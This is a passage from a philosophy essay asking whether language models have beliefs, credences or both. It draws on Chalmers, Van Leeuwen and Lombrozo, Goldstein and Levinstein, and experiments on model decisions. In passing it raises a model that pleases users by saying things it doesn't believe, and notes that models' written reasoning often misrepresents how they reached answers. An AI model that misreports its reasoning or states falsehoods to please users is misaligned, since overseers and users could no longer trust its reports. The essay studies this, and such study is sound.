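A proof that humans have both belief and credence, and that neither reduces to the other, wouldn't show that language models have both. Many dualists think people need belief because their capacity for reasoning is limited. A language model has different limits, so it may not need belief, or may need it for other tasks. Likewise, a proof that humans have only credences wouldn't rule out a machine with a separate state for settled questions.

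Chalmers considers the objection that human psychology may be a poor guide to AI. He replies that at least one principle should carry over, because it is part of what believing and desiring are. The principle is that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it wants. This is plausible, but it doesn't help us choose between the three views, since we can state the principle just as well with credences.

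Chalmers considers whether the nature of belief depends on undiscovered facts about human brains. If it does, Martians who seem to have beliefs might not have any. He doubts that the word "belief" is so narrow, and adds that if it is, we can define a broader notion that covers Martians and machines.

"The human question" therefore combines two questions: what it would take to have each attitude, and which attitudes humans have. A researcher studying machines needs to answer only the first. Philosophers have described several candidates, such as a state that makes a system ignore the chance that a claim is false, and she can look for a state that fits one of these descriptions without knowing whether humans have it. This is the best reason to reject the fourth premise. She will know what the state does, although she won't know whether to call it "belief".

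Studying machines might help with the human question. Chalmers thinks AI will be a good testing ground for theories about what gives mental states their content. If a model reasoned well using only graded states, dualists would find it harder to argue that any limited reasoner needs both beliefs and credences.

### Several kinds of belief

The human question may also have no single answer. Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo point out in *The Puzzle of Belief* (2023) that for any property that might define belief, some beliefs seem to lack it. For example, many philosophers say that nobody can decide to believe something, yet some people appear to adopt religious beliefs by choice. Replacing belief with subjective probability doesn't help much, because subjective probability is also hard to define and people can hold religious or political beliefs that are central to their identity without thinking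 them very probable.

Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo propose that there are several kinds of believing, each with its own cluster of properties. One kind might be involuntary, respond to evidence and stay the same in every context, while another might be voluntary and matter only in some settings. They expect the clusters to match the purposes that beliefs serve. Most beliefs help people keep track of the world, but others signal group membership or bring a sense of peace.

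Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo also warn against thinking of beliefs as separate objects in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who knows the illusion sees them as unequal but believes they are equal. People can also have a memory of something they believe never happened. They conclude that believing is a way of processing a representation, wherever the representation comes from. The same distinction matters for language models, because finding a representation in a model is not enough to show that the model believes it. A model summarising a detective story has to represent the butler as the murderer, but it doesn't follow that it believes any real butler is a murderer.

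If pluralism is right, there may be no single attitude to describe, so the demand to settle the human question seems misplaced. But pluralism doesn't make the first premise false, because a researcher still has to say which kind of believing she is looking for. She could start by asking whether a state responds to evidence, survives a change of topic and guides action, and then see which of these properties occur together. For example, when Slocum and colleagues challenged models, the models gave up claims given in a prompt more easily than claims learned through fine-tuning. A pluralist could treat these as two kinds of machine belief without asking which is the real one.

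A different kind of believing can be hard to tell from an ordinary belief with unusual content. Van Leeuwen has argued elsewhere that many religious people don't believe what they profess, because they don't act or reason as believers would. *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024) replies that in many such cases, though far from all, the content of the belief explains the unusual behaviour. The same problem arises for machines. Suppose a model says that a bank is "the most trusted in the country" but doesn't use this claim when it advises a customer where to save. It might have a weaker attitude to the claim, or it might fully accept a claim too vague to affect the advice. Defenders of the belief-first view and their opponents also disagree about whether a difference lies in the attitude or in its content.

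### Disagreements about the word

Chalmers suspects that several notions are close to our ordinary notion of belief. He calls them belief₁, belief₂ and so on, and suspects that disputes about which of them is *really* belief are at least partly verbal. He thinks people can still have substantive disagreements about which systems have the states that each notion describes.

Restating a disagreement without the word "belief" can help show whether it is only about the word. Clarke and Dorst could agree about everything in a person's mind and still disagree about whether "belief" means being sure of something or thinking it likely. But two researchers could disagree about whether a model has a state, distinct from its confidence, that makes it stop allowing for error, without using the word "belief" at all. Experiments on the model can help resolve this second disagreement even if nobody resolves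 the first.

### Belief without a particular inner state

The argument for settling the human question first assumes that a researcher is looking for a representation, but some theories of belief don't require one. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* contrasts representationalism, which requires an inner representation, with interpretationism, which requires only complex behaviour that beliefs best explain. For an interpretationist, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Dispositionalism also requires no particular inner mechanism.

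Interpretationists can still look inside a machine. Chalmers contrasts Donald Davidson, whose interpreter can use only behaviour, with Lewis, whose interpreter may use every physical fact about a person. Chalmers's own proposal for AI follows Lewis and lets the interpreter use a network's activations. On these theories, the interpretation must fit the facts, but the beliefs it attributes needn't correspond to separate parts of the network.

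Part of the choice between belief and credence may disappear on some theories of mind. Jackson notes that on the measure theory of mind, the line between an attitude and its content depends on the system we use to describe them, much as the number we give a temperature depends on the scale. Having a credence of 0.8 in rain and believing that rain is 0.8 likely would then be the same psychological state described in two ways. She allows that some of her arguments may not apply on interpretationism either. If two interpretations predict all the same behaviour, an interpretationist has little reason to say that only one of them is correct.

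Dualism is different because it predicts different behaviour. Two people might bet at the same odds that a train will be on time, yet one plans her evening as if it certainly will be, while the other leaves a gap in case it is late. An interpreter who records only their credences can't explain this difference unless the two also have different preferences. A dispositionalist can say that both are disposed to bet at those odds, but only the first is disposed to take it for granted that the train will be on time. The dispositionalist can then ask whether a machine has either disposition or both.

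Smolin and Wilder in effect ran an interpretationist test for credence. A single number can encode any behaviour if the rule for getting from the number to an action is flexible enough, which would make the test too easy to pass, so they required the model to become steadily more likely to choose an action as the number rose. The number still predicted capable models' behaviour well, even when Smolin and Wilder estimated the decision rules in two subject areas and applied them to a third.

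They also found that the most capable models came closer to switching sharply from one action to another at a particular level of confidence. This isn't good evidence that outright belief begins at a threshold, because someone with only credences should also switch sharply. If a missed disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should order a test whenever her credence in the disease is above 1/3, but nobody would say that, with a credence of 0.34, she believes the patient has the disease.

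### Agents that carry out long tasks

Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models for a practical reason. In 2024 they wrote that models' behaviour was "quite limited" and that models didn't plan for the long term, so behaviour alone couldn't reveal stable beliefs.

The claim about planning is now out of date, and Levinstein's more recent paper with Goldstein explains why. Coding agents are language models that can use tools such as code editors and file systems. They can divide a large software project into smaller goals, write code in many files, test it and change their plans when something fails. They often write out a plan and then follow it. Goldstein and Levinstein say an interpretationist would naturally describe this in terms of beliefs about the code, a desire to do what the user asked and an intention to follow the plan.

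Three things may make it harder to tell whether an AI agent has beliefs. Users set its goals, it starts each session without memories of earlier ones, and its training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies that depend on how a prompt is worded. The first seems the least serious. An employee who is told what to build still has beliefs about how to build it, and knowing an agent's goal makes its beliefs easier to infer from its actions. Lack of memory limits how long an agent can hold a belief but doesn't prevent it from having one during a session.

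Instability is a greater problem, as Goldstein and Levinstein recognise. If a small change in a prompt changes what the agent seems to think, it is hard to say what it believes. They suggest that each session might involve a different agent, so that one playing chess wants to win and one writing a poem doesn't care about chess. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The second suggestion lets us keep attributing beliefs to the model, but it makes the model's statements poor evidence of what those beliefs are.

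Agents' choices under risk are useful evidence because they don't depend on what the agents say, but each choice reflects both confidence and values. Suppose an agent can release some code now or test it first. Testing costs 1 unit in delay and catches every fault, and releasing faulty code costs 50. If the agent's credence that the code works is c, releasing it untested has an expected cost of

> (1 − c) × 50

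This is less than 1 only if c is above 0.98. If the agent assigns a loss of only 10 to a failure, it should release the code at any credence above 0.9. Someone who sees it skip the tests therefore can't tell whether it is very confident or assigns failure a small loss. Varying the losses would help, but only if the agent adopts the losses it is given. Smolin and Wilder found that less capable models sometimes seemed to act on one underlying level of confidence without matching it correctly to the odds or thresholds in their instructions.

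Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised tests that don't require knowing what a model values. They asked models for the probability that a patient had some condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them to make a decision about the same patient. The first test is whether the decision gives any clue to the patient's condition beyond the stated probability. It shouldn't if that probability contains everything the model is using to judge whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.3 but treats 40 of them, and those 40 turn out to be ill more often than the rest. Its decisions must then reflect information it left out of the 0.3. The second test is whether the model's choices shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises.

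In four medical settings, the models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities, although the gap was small for the strongest models. Even a perfect result would show only that a roughly rational agent with those credences could have made the same choices. Yamin and colleagues also have to assume that what a model values depends only on its action and on whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, we could explain any pattern of choices by saying that the model prefers each action in the case where it took it, without attributing any beliefs about illness to the model.

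*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a gambling experiment in which GPT-4.1, an older model, behaved differently depending on the economic identity it was told to adopt. Its risk scores didn't predict the size of its bets as they would have if it were consistent. A model's bets could change because its character values different things, even if its confidence stays the same. GPT-4.1 also adjusted its beliefs only weakly in response to its wins and losses, so a researcher couldn't safely infer its credences from its bets.

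Long tasks, unlike single bets, show whether an agent goes on relying on a claim. Suppose an agent reads a file, concludes that a program uses a certain database and writes forty more files on that assumption. If it doesn't check again while nothing important is at risk, but does once the user mentions that a mistake would erase customers' records, it is behaving much as Ross and Schroeder expect a believer to behave. An agent with a credence of 0.99 and no separate belief might do the same, since checking becomes worthwhile when a mistake would do more harm. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need cases where the extra risk already justifies checking but nothing has drawn the agent's attention to it. The agent's written plan can't settle the matter because, as Chalmers notes, a model's written reasoning often misrepresents how it reached its answer. Changing the agent's activations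 during the task, as in the example of the museum and the ferry, would be a better test.
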